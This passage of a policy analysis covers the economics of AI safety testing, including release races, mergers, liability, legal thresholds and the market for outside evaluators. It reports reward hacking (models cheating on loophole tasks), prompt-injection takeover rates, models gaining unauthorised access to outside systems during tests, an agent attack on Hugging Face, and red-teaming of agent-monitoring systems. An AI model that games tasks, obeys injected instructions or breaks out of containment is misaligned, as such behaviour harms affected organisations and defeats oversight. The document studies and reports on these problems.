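The second row shows that agreements covering only timing can be dangerous. In the waiting example, such an agreement nearly triples the chance of disaster. It still benefits society if the harm from a disaster is less than about 3.2 times 1 + C, the total benefit of a safe system in one period. If the harm is greater, the public is better off with two rivals who are each reluctant to release first.

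A merger does not change the gap between liability and harm. With a liability of 3 and a harm of 30, the merged company still releases at once when the danger is 20 percent, although society would want a test. Merging does help a little by combining what the firms can pay, provided the courts can collect it. If two firms that could each pay $1 trillion merge, the new company can pay for an eighth of a $16 trillion disaster instead of a sixteenth.

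### Harm that can't be withdrawn, and partial release

The model assumes that a firm can end the harm from an unsafe system by withdrawing it. This fits a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. If an unsafe release did the same damage again in the second period, and the firm had to pay for it again, the single firm in the first example would release at once only below 16 percent, instead of 29 percent. Irreversible harm should therefore make firms test more, but only if they are liable for it.

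In the model, any danger also becomes apparent as soon as a system is released. If danger instead takes years to appear, a few months without problems after a rival's release are little evidence of safety, and a firm that waited for them may wrongly conclude that its own system is safe.

Firms can also give limited access to a model instead of releasing it fully or withholding it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) analyses such choices for AI that can also help attackers. Choosing liability and release timing together can lead to withholding, staged access or immediate release. A longer preparation period calls for liability at least as high as a shorter one does, because the incentive from liability can then take effect while attackers still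 lack access.

The model has only two firms, so it can't show what happens when five developers become four and each still has three rivals to beat or wait for. Choi and colleagues also leave out how much firms invest in safety, so their model explains whether a firm tests before release but not how many testers it employs.

### If the results are public

Rivals could get much of the benefit of pooling their test results by publishing them instead of merging. In the race example, if each firm could see the other's test result before the second period, two firms that both tested would earn 0.304 each, up from 0.136. That is more than the 0.185 a firm earns by releasing alone, so a race would no longer be inevitable. The firms might still race, because a firm that expects its rival to release does better by releasing too.

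When tests cost money, publishing results creates another kind of free riding. In the same example, a second test saves the two firms a combined 0.168 in expected liability, split equally, so neither would pay more than 0.084 for it. A merged company would pay up to 0.168.

In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) study firms whose findings about harm are always public. Each firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harms. If it puts 30 percent into investigation, it has a 30 percent chance of discovering the harm but is less likely to develop the product. As an example of this trade-off, they cite an OpenAI team on long-term risks that was promised 20 percent of the company's computing power, never got it, and was later disbanded.

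When two firms compete for a market that only one can win, each investigates less than a firm without rivals would. Whether the public learns more or less depends on how far luck decides the winner. Figueroa and colleagues give a numerical example in which a single firm puts 47.5 percent of its resources into investigation:

| Role of luck (standard deviation) | Share each rival spends on investigation | Chance that at least one finds the harm |
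|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 18.1% | 32.9% |
| 1.5 | 26.9% | 46.6% |
| 2.0 | 30.8% | 52.1% |

When luck matters little, a firm that takes any resources from development will probably lose the market, so neither firm investigates. In the third row, the rivals together spend 13 percent more on investigation than the single firm but are slightly less likely to find the harm, because sometimes both find it. The single firm has half the rivals' combined resources, so the comparison fits a merger that halves the combined budget better than one that preserves it.

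In the model by Choi and colleagues, a firm is liable when a disaster happens, whether or not it looked for the danger, so testing can save it money. In the model by Figueroa and colleagues, however, a regulator can fine a firm only with proof of harm, and the firm's own investigation may supply that proof.

They find that if the rules lead the regulator to make efficient decisions, firms don't investigate at all. When the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so investigating can only lead to a fine for the firm. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such a product, but the firm gains nothing by producing evidence to avoid the ban, because the fines needed to make the regulator investigate properly take all the profit from a product it allows.

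To get firms to investigate, the rules have to allow bans without proof and keep fines below the maximum. In one set of examples, where a product is worth 2 to society before counting its harm, such rules become worthwhile only once the expected harm reaches about 1.65. When the expected harm is 1.49, the firm would ideally spend 40 percent of its resources on investigation, but under the best achievable rules it spends nothing.

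All of this applies to products that a firm can't easily change after discovering a harm. An AI developer can often retrain a model or add safeguards, which makes finding a fault early more valuable. A developer may also be able to keep its findings secret, a possibility that Figueroa and colleagues leave for later work. They expect regulators would respond to such secrecy with more investigations and bans, which could discourage firms from looking for harm or push them to look harder to avoid a ban.

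## New developers, legal thresholds and the response of established ones

The release models of Choi, Figueroa and their colleagues take the number of firms as given. But the cost of testing and the rules about who must test can change how many developers there are and how careful new ones need to be.

### What testing costs a small developer

The cost of a test suite barely depends on the number of customers, so it takes up a larger share of a small developer's revenue. A testing programme that costs $10 million a year would take up 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion and 10 percent for one that earns $100 million.

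Training usually costs far more than the testing programme. Testing would add a tenth to the costs of a company that spends $100 million training a model from scratch, roughly what GPT-4 cost, but would triple the costs of a company that adapts somebody else's model for $5 million. Testing costs alone are therefore unlikely to stop a well-funded company from developing frontier models, but they could matter a lot to companies that follow the frontier on small budgets.

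A textbook model of entry illustrates how compulsory testing affects total safety-testing capacity. In the model, n identical firms compete on quantity, each earns 3,600/(n + 1)² million dollars before fixed costs, and firms enter as long as they can cover those costs. If training costs each firm $100 million and testing is not required, five firms enter and each breaks even. The table adds a compulsory testing cost.

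| Required testing per firm ($ million) | Firms that enter | Total testing ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 44 | 4 | 176 |
| 45 | 3 | 135 |
| 125 | 3 | 375 |

Raising the requirement from $44 million to $45 million drives out one firm and cuts total testing by 23 percent, even though each remaining firm tests slightly more to meet the higher requirement. A much stricter requirement raises total testing above its level at $44 million, despite the loss of that firm.

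An entrant can test less if it has no legal duty to test, and it can also buy tests instead of building them. In the earlier example, a suite cost 10 units to build and 1 to run on each model, so a developer with one model would pay 11 to build and run its own. If an outside evaluator spread the building cost over five such developers, each would pay 3. Published suites cost even less, but they have problems with leaked questions and shared blind spots.

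Finally, an entrant can build on a model that another company has already tested. This saves the most money, but further training can weaken a model's safeguards, so the original test results may no longer hold.

### What the followers disclose

The most recent independent comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which came out in July and uses evidence up to June 3. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, had seven outside experts grade nine companies from A to F, with an A worth 4.0 points.

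| Company | Overall score | Grade for assessing risks | Grade for safety framework | Published a framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | No | No |
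| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No | No |

The three leaders all documented tests on versions of their models without safeguards, worked with outside testers and paid rewards to people who found faults. Meta had increased its internal and external testing but did not test for manipulation. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, which had no data on whether its models could automate AI research. xAI also had no procedure linking breaches of its own danger thresholds to release decisions. The reviewers found little or nothing to assess for the other four companies.

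The leading developers' testing also has gaps. None of the nine companies ran uplift trials with human participants on its flagship model, and almost none had a truly independent review of its tests. OpenAI disclosed that it was using the model widely in-house before outside testers finished.

These grades measure disclosure at least as much as testing. The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public documents and could not verify companies' claims. Chinese developers also work under different rules, which require them to file their algorithms with the authorities and pass security assessments before release. No binding national rule in China specifically addresses frontier risks such as help with weapons. A Chinese company may therefore do a good deal of compulsory testing that does not raise its grade.

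Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers disclosure more broadly, including training data and computing power. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new criteria and from adding companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But IBM, which is not a frontier developer, scored 95, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were in the middle.

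The cost of testing doesn't explain these differences very well. Meta and Alibaba can easily afford a testing programme. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is younger than most of its rivals but has the highest score on the safety index. The differences probably depend more on what the companies choose to do and on the consequences they face if they don't test.

### Reputation and room for entrants

An established developer may have more to lose from a scandal than a new one. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models how this affects market entry. In the model, an incumbent and an entrant compete for customers, who choose the better-performing product. Each company suffers reputational damage if its safety violations exceed a limit. The entrant has a looser limit because regulators and the public watch it less closely.

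Both companies train by regression, which means fitting a formula to examples. One formula would give the most useful answers and another the safest, and L measures how far apart they are. A company labels a share α of its examples with useful answers and the rest with safe ones. With unlimited data, it ends up with a performance loss of (1 − α)²L and a safety violation of α²L. If its limit is τ, it sets α = √(τ/L), and its performance loss is

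(√L − √τ)².

More data can't reduce this loss, because it comes from the safety limit. An entrant with no limit trains only on useful answers, and its loss shrinks with its number of examples N in proportion to N^(−ν). It catches up with the incumbent once N reaches roughly

(√L − √τ)^(−2/ν).

A rival with a finite amount of data can therefore compete even with an incumbent that has unlimited data. Jagadeesan and colleagues take 0.34 as a realistic ν for language models. If L is 1 and the incumbent's limit is 0.81, its loss is 0.01. Tightening the limit to 0.64 raises the loss to 0.04, and the entrant then needs about 1/59 as much data to catch up.

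In the model, if two equal incumbents merge and pool their data, the leading company has twice as much as before. When data is scarce, an entrant also needs twice as much as before. Over a middle range, the entrant needs only about 1.7 times as much, and once the incumbent has plenty, the entrant needs no more than before. If the merged company also attracts closer scrutiny, entry becomes easier. A new, less careful developer might then enter, leaving the number of developers the same as before the merger.

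An entrant that faces some safety limit finds it harder to catch up. How much harder depends on the gap between the performance losses that the incumbent's and the entrant's limits would cause with unlimited data. Halving a wide gap multiplies the data the entrant needs by about 8, and halving a narrower one multiplies it by about 15 or more. In this model, equal rules for everyone would thus protect incumbents, while stricter rules for dominant companies would encourage entry at a cost to safety. Jagadeesan and colleagues call the second outcome a race to the bottom.

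They assume rather than derive that entrants face a looser limit. Some evidence supports the assumption. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at first so that officials could assess it. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two of its models. Private scrutiny is uneven too. In a summary of the safety index, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says the index is meant to create reputational pressure on developers. But the index does not grade Moonshot or Xiaomi, although Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored higher than the DeepSeek and xAI models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index in June.

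xAI drew heavy criticism when people used its Grok chatbot to create sexual images, including of minors. The company was well behind the leading developers but already famous. Exposure to public criticism may depend more on how well known a company is than on how long it has been in the market or how good its models are.

The assumed conflict between safety and performance is also doubtful for some risks. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, tested how often models exploited loopholes to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, and that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8 percent of cases. Customers who want working software don't want a model that cheats. In the regression model, the closer the safe answers are to the useful ones, the less an entrant gains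 from ignoring safety. The regression model is more convincing for refusals, since an AI model that refuses dangerous requests will probably refuse some harmless ones too.

This concerns testing only indirectly. The entrant saves by training on fewer safe answers, and it could in principle run every existing test and still release the model. But a looser limit on violations gives it less reason to look for them.

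### Who must test by law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The main duties apply to those whose revenue, combined with that of companies under common control, also exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, but they choose which tests to run. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise the results of their risk assessments and the extent to which they involved outside evaluators.

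Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. It uses the same two thresholds and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which would bring more work to outside evaluators.

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and requires more of developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, regardless of the developer's revenue. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (red-teaming). The European Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold.

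A merger can bring more models under the American laws. Suppose two developers each have revenue of $300 million and one model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Neither counts as large in California. If they merge, their revenue is $600 million, and the heavier duties will apply to both lines of models from the following year. The American threshold for computing power applies to each model separately, so two models trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations each would stay below it after a merger. The merged company could, however, use its combined chips to train a bigger model that crosses the threshold.

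A merger between two of the five American frontier developers would probably bring no additional models under the law, because all five very likely exceed both thresholds already or belong to groups that do. The merged company would, however, publish one framework instead of two.

The revenue threshold is unlikely to deter anyone from starting a company, since the heavier duties apply only to companies that have already succeeded. It could discourage a developer just below the threshold from growing past it. If compliance costs $10 million a year, the added revenue from growing from $495 million to $505 million would only cover that cost. But a company growing as quickly as the leading developers have would pass through that range within weeks.

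The computing threshold is easier to stay under, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Suppose the amount needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. Four months after one developer trained a model with 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, a follower could match it with 0.9 × 10²⁶. The follower would have no duties under the Californian law for its model, even though the model would be as dangerous as the first and would still exceed the European threshold.

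### When a weak rule falls on one party

Exempting one company can also change what another does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a "generalist" that builds a model and a "specialist" that adapts it for a particular use. The generalist first raises safety from zero to β₀ at a cost of β₀². The specialist then raises it to β₁ at a cost of (β₁ − β₀)². In the simplest version, the final product earns revenue of β₁, which the two companies share.

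If the generalist and the specialist split the revenue equally and there are no rules, each contributes 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.50. But if a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.49, the generalist can contribute nothing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The specialist complies because a tiny profit is better than none, and the product ends up at 0.49, less safe than without the rule.

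| | Generalist's contribution | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, some such weak rule backfires whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The problem is worse when the generalist's share is larger.

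The last row shows that rules on both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer. Without such rules, each company stops too early because it pays the full cost of its own work but gets only half the revenue. By the same arithmetic, a merger between the two would reach a safety level of 1.00 without any rule, because the merged company would keep all the revenue. But this would be a merger between a supplier and its customer, so the result is not evidence that merging two rival developers would have the same effect.

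The American laws put their main duties on the large developer, so they avoid the risk of regulating only the companies that sell finished applications, such as a medical chatbot built on a rented model. If a rule on those companies alone were weak, the developer of the underlying model might cut tests that every application relies on. In one of the paper's examples, with three specialist companies, a rule on the generalist developer alone slightly raised safety in all three products.

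### Policies that loosen when a rival moves first

Established developers respond to less careful rivals by making their own safety commitments depend on what those rivals do. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

Anthropic had promised not to continue development without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. It now commits to considering a delay only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and judges the risk of catastrophe to be significant. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research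 at the frontier.

OpenAI's clause concerns safeguards rather than pauses. Under its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. It must first confirm that the release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

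A merger would affect the two policies differently. Anthropic's depends on its lead, as safety does in Armstrong's racing model, so a merger helps if it puts a company with such a policy further ahead and hurts if it creates a strong second. OpenAI's depends on whether any rival breaks ranks. If each of four rivals has a 20 percent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

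1 − 0.8⁴ = 59 percent.

The chance is 49 percent with three rivals. But the clause covers any developer with a sufficiently dangerous model, so there may be more than three, and with eight the chance is 83 percent.

If several companies adopt clauses like OpenAI's, the least careful developer may set the standard for all of them. Suppose four companies have safeguards worth 10 on some scale, and a fifth releases an equally capable model with safeguards worth 4. Each of the four could then lower its safeguards to just above 4, provided it can argue that this hardly changes the overall risk. A careful company could remove this justification by buying the fifth and applying its own safeguards, but a merger between two of the careful four would not remove it.

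The reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and they want pledges to pause that do not depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes more broadly that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. Anthropic's argument has some force, because one company's pause does little if four others catch up within weeks. It is a weaker reason for dropping the promise altogether, since a developer could have kept a firm limit for the most extreme dangers and made only the rest conditional.

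These clauses affect what a company does after a worrying test result more than how much it tests. The reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework credit for including outside reviews of its risk reports. OpenAI's clause might even create some extra testing, because the company would probably have to examine both its own safeguards and a rival's to show that its own are stronger. But a test is less useful if a bad result no longer stops a release, and managers may eventually take this into account when they set the testing budget.

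### Open-weight models a few months behind

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. If two leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic merged and dropped one line of models, the open-weight developers Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek would still release theirs, and each of those models would still need testing.

The lag also limits how long leading developers' safety policies can hold. If a leading developer discovers in January that its newest model can help with a dangerous task, a model that anyone can download may be able to do the same by May. That release could meet the main condition of OpenAI's clause, even if every frontier company had behaved well. But four months is an average for general ability, and the lag for any particular danger could be longer or shorter.

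iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate in Gray Swan's tests. Attackers who hid instructions in material that a model was reading took over an open Nvidia model within 15 attempts 94.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. One exception was Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated on 62.8 percent of the tasks with loopholes.

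When a test first reveals a danger in a leading developer's model, evaluators can look for the same danger in the open-weight models that followers release a few months later. Evaluators don't need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model, because anyone with enough computing power can download the weights, remove the safeguards and see what the model can do. The developer has little reason to pay for this testing, so evaluators have to find funding elsewhere.

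## Outside evaluators with few customers

Donors and governments can pay outside evaluators, but usually only the developer can let them test an unreleased model. When two developers merge, evaluators have one fewer company to ask for access.

### The evaluators in late 2026

The head of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the world has a few dozen evaluation organisations. Far fewer work closely with frontier developers. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* describes a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, and names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

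METR lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team. It had 20 employees when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it in 2024. Its funding has grown much faster. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, donors had committed around $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates* page. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies.

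SecureBio, the non-profit behind the virology test that OpenAI and Anthropic both use, also works for governments. It reports that it belongs to a consortium that won a three-year contract to help the European Commission monitor chemical, biological and nuclear risks from AI. Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, raised $80 million from investors in 2025. The largest firm in the field is Accenture, a consultancy whose AI business, Faculty, began working with Anthropic in September 2026.

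The UK's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million of public money, and it also helps fund METR. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department.

### What a large customer can demand

In July 2026, evaluators told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that some of them had only days to study a model before release, when they used to have weeks. They also said that researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit, so they couldn't run large tests in the time they had.

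Tests had also become more expensive to build and run. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a harder cybersecurity test based on unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said that to do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. For a test with 20 flaws, the information alone would cost $1 million to $2 million.

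Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing windows, limited access and expensive tests all stem from the arrangement being voluntary. Developers choose whether to give access, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side". Voluntary access explains the short windows better than it explains the price of software flaws, which would be high whoever the customer was.

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6 Astra is a well-documented example of a short testing period. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but it then got only four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release.

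A merger can make it harder for an evaluator to refuse such terms. Suppose an evaluator has costs of $8 million a year and earns $2 million from each of five developers. It can refuse one developer's terms, lose the contract and still break even. If two of the developers merge and keep both contracts, the merged company pays the evaluator $4 million a year. Losing that company would leave the evaluator $2 million short, so it can no longer afford to refuse. If the merged company instead cancels one contract as a duplicate, the evaluator just breaks even, and losing any of its four remaining contracts would make it lose money.

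Non-profits that charge nothing avoid this problem but still need developers to give them access to models. METR used the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026). If one of the four had refused, METR would have lost a quarter of the companies it wanted to study. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers.

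### Fewer developers, more time for each

Fewer developers could also mean more thorough outside testing. In the earlier example, ten independent teams were divided evenly among five developers, and each pair of teams had a 0.64 chance of finding a given fault in its developer's model. If a merger leaves four developers with one model each, two of the models can get three teams each while the others keep two, and the average chance rises to 0.71. This gain requires the merged company to drop one of its two models and all ten teams to stay in business.

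The teams must also get enough time with each model. An evaluator with ten testers who each work 50 weeks a year has 500 tester-weeks. It can give each model 20 tester-weeks if it tests 25 models a year, or 25 tester-weeks if a merger cuts the number to 20. But if developers allow only one week per model, the ten testers can work at most ten tester-weeks on each, before or after the merger. They would then be idle for part of the year, and the merger would leave them idle for longer.

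When developers give evaluators more time, even one or two people can find a lot. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, also successfully. Adding a second evaluator for three weeks would have cost either developer very little. Developers' willingness to give evaluators access therefore probably limits this kind of testing more than the number of evaluators does.

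### One supplier's error at several developers

Developers can also depend on the same evaluator. In 2026, Google, Meta and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests run with Irregular. Willison (2026) quotes a report that Google had confirmed three such hacks from May, and a statement in which Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular that gave Meta's model internet access. In ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'*, an Irregular spokesperson said that Meta's case involved the same fault that Anthropic had already disclosed, and that Irregular was improving its security.

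ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* also links Irregular to an incident involving OpenAI. That incident was separate from the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test.

Sharing a supplier can raise the chance that errors affect every developer at once, though it does not by itself raise the average number affected. Suppose each supplier has a 10 percent chance in a given year of making a serious error that affects all its customers. Whether five developers use five suppliers or share one, an average of half a developer is affected each year. But the chance that all five are affected in the same year is 1 in 10 with a shared supplier, compared with 1 in 100,000 with separate suppliers if their errors are independent.

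If several developers stop testing at once, others have less testing to learn from. Anthropic paused its external cybersecurity tests after the incidents and later resumed them with new controls, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. One advantage of a shared supplier is that it can fix a fault for all its customers once it finds it. In this case, though, several developers had incidents before the fault became public.

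A merger between developers can also make the evaluation market more concentrated. If the two companies used different evaluators and the merged company keeps only one, the other may not survive on its remaining customers.

Acquisitions can have the same effect. In 2024, Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, which tested AI models for weaknesses. In 2025, the security companies F5 and Check Point bought CalypsoAI and Lakera, which sold similar services. The acquired firms mainly served businesses that use AI, so the acquisitions probably took little away from frontier testing directly, though they put experienced testers to work on the buyers' products.

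A purchase by a frontier developer would matter more, because its rivals would be unlikely to let the evaluator's staff see their unreleased models. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes software that businesses use to test their own AI applications. The Information reported that OpenAI also considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. It now works inside OpenAI as one of the company's outside evaluators.

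### Who pays the auditor

The most direct evidence from other industries about what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year these auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

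Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59 percent actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how their accuracy was checked all at once, so it can't show how much random assignment alone would achieve.

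More competition among auditors doesn't necessarily help. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues found that vehicle emissions testing facilities in New York State passed more vehicles when they had more competitors nearby. These facilities were also more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed, which suggests that drivers were shopping for a lenient test. The study was observational, but it covered 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities.

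Becker and Milbourn (2011) found something similar in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate how likely they are to repay, and two agencies, Moody's and S&P, long dominated the business. Becker and Milbourn compared industries and years in which the market share of a third agency, Fitch, differed. Where Fitch's share was one standard deviation higher, the two older agencies' ratings were between a tenth and half of a step more favourable. Their ratings also became worse at predicting defaults.

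So having more AI evaluators could weaken outside testing if developers can choose the most lenient, which is a reason to be cautious about paying for new evaluators without changing who selects them. A merger between developers makes the merged company's business more valuable to each evaluator, though it does not give the company more evaluators to choose from. None of the three studies measured this effect, because their subjects were car owners, factories and bond issuers, which are far more numerous than frontier developers.

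No one seems to have made a comparable measurement of whether AI evaluators soften their findings. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, some evaluators, such as METR, take no fees from the companies they assess. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose which evaluators get access, and a developer can reward a lenient evaluator with better access as well as with money.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. Embedded evaluators work on the premises with access comparable to an employee's, so they can follow a model's training and question the staff who make decisions about it.

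Accenture was the first partner Anthropic named. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, a combined average of at least $400 million a year and far more than METR has raised. But Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without evaluation fees, which ought to make it harder to pressure, but a critical report could endanger its other business with Anthropic.

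Anthropic and OpenAI at first wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They feared evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would bar embedded evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic said the claim about control did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

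On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators a month later. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls well short of what Altman promised.

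| Evaluator | Developer | Task | Known size or length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological part of a risk report | Not announced | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people, four months | Can use staff conversations only if OpenAI or other evidence confirms them |
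| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Not announced | Narrower than the survey METR proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and correcting training | Not announced | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Embedding evaluators solves some of the problems that evaluators described in July. A METR employee working inside Anthropic doesn't have to fit an assessment into the last four days before a release, and can notice dangers during training, when a model may already be able to cause harm. But none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, and thezvi considers that kind of check a primary purpose of embedding.

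The number of people is also small. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would struggle even to read all the documents. Yet six is about a quarter of the technical staff METR lists. If METR placed a team of that size at each of the five American developers, it would need 30 people for this work alone.

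A merger would ease that shortage, because 30 people could form four teams of seven or eight. It could also remove some of the reasons for secrecy. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR's embedded team can't share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. If two developers merged, evaluators could compare both developers' models without carrying secrets between rivals.

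If developers insist on exclusive evaluators, the shortage will get worse. Suppose there are five developers and six organisations qualified to do this work. Without exclusivity, each developer could in principle work with all six. With exclusivity, four developers would have one evaluator each and the fifth would have two, so most claims would never get a second, independent check.

Secure computing environments could make exclusivity less necessary. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini in an environment where Google couldn't see the questions and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights. One evaluator could test several rivals this way without learning how to copy their models. The method doesn't guarantee publication, and AVERI gave these results only to Google.

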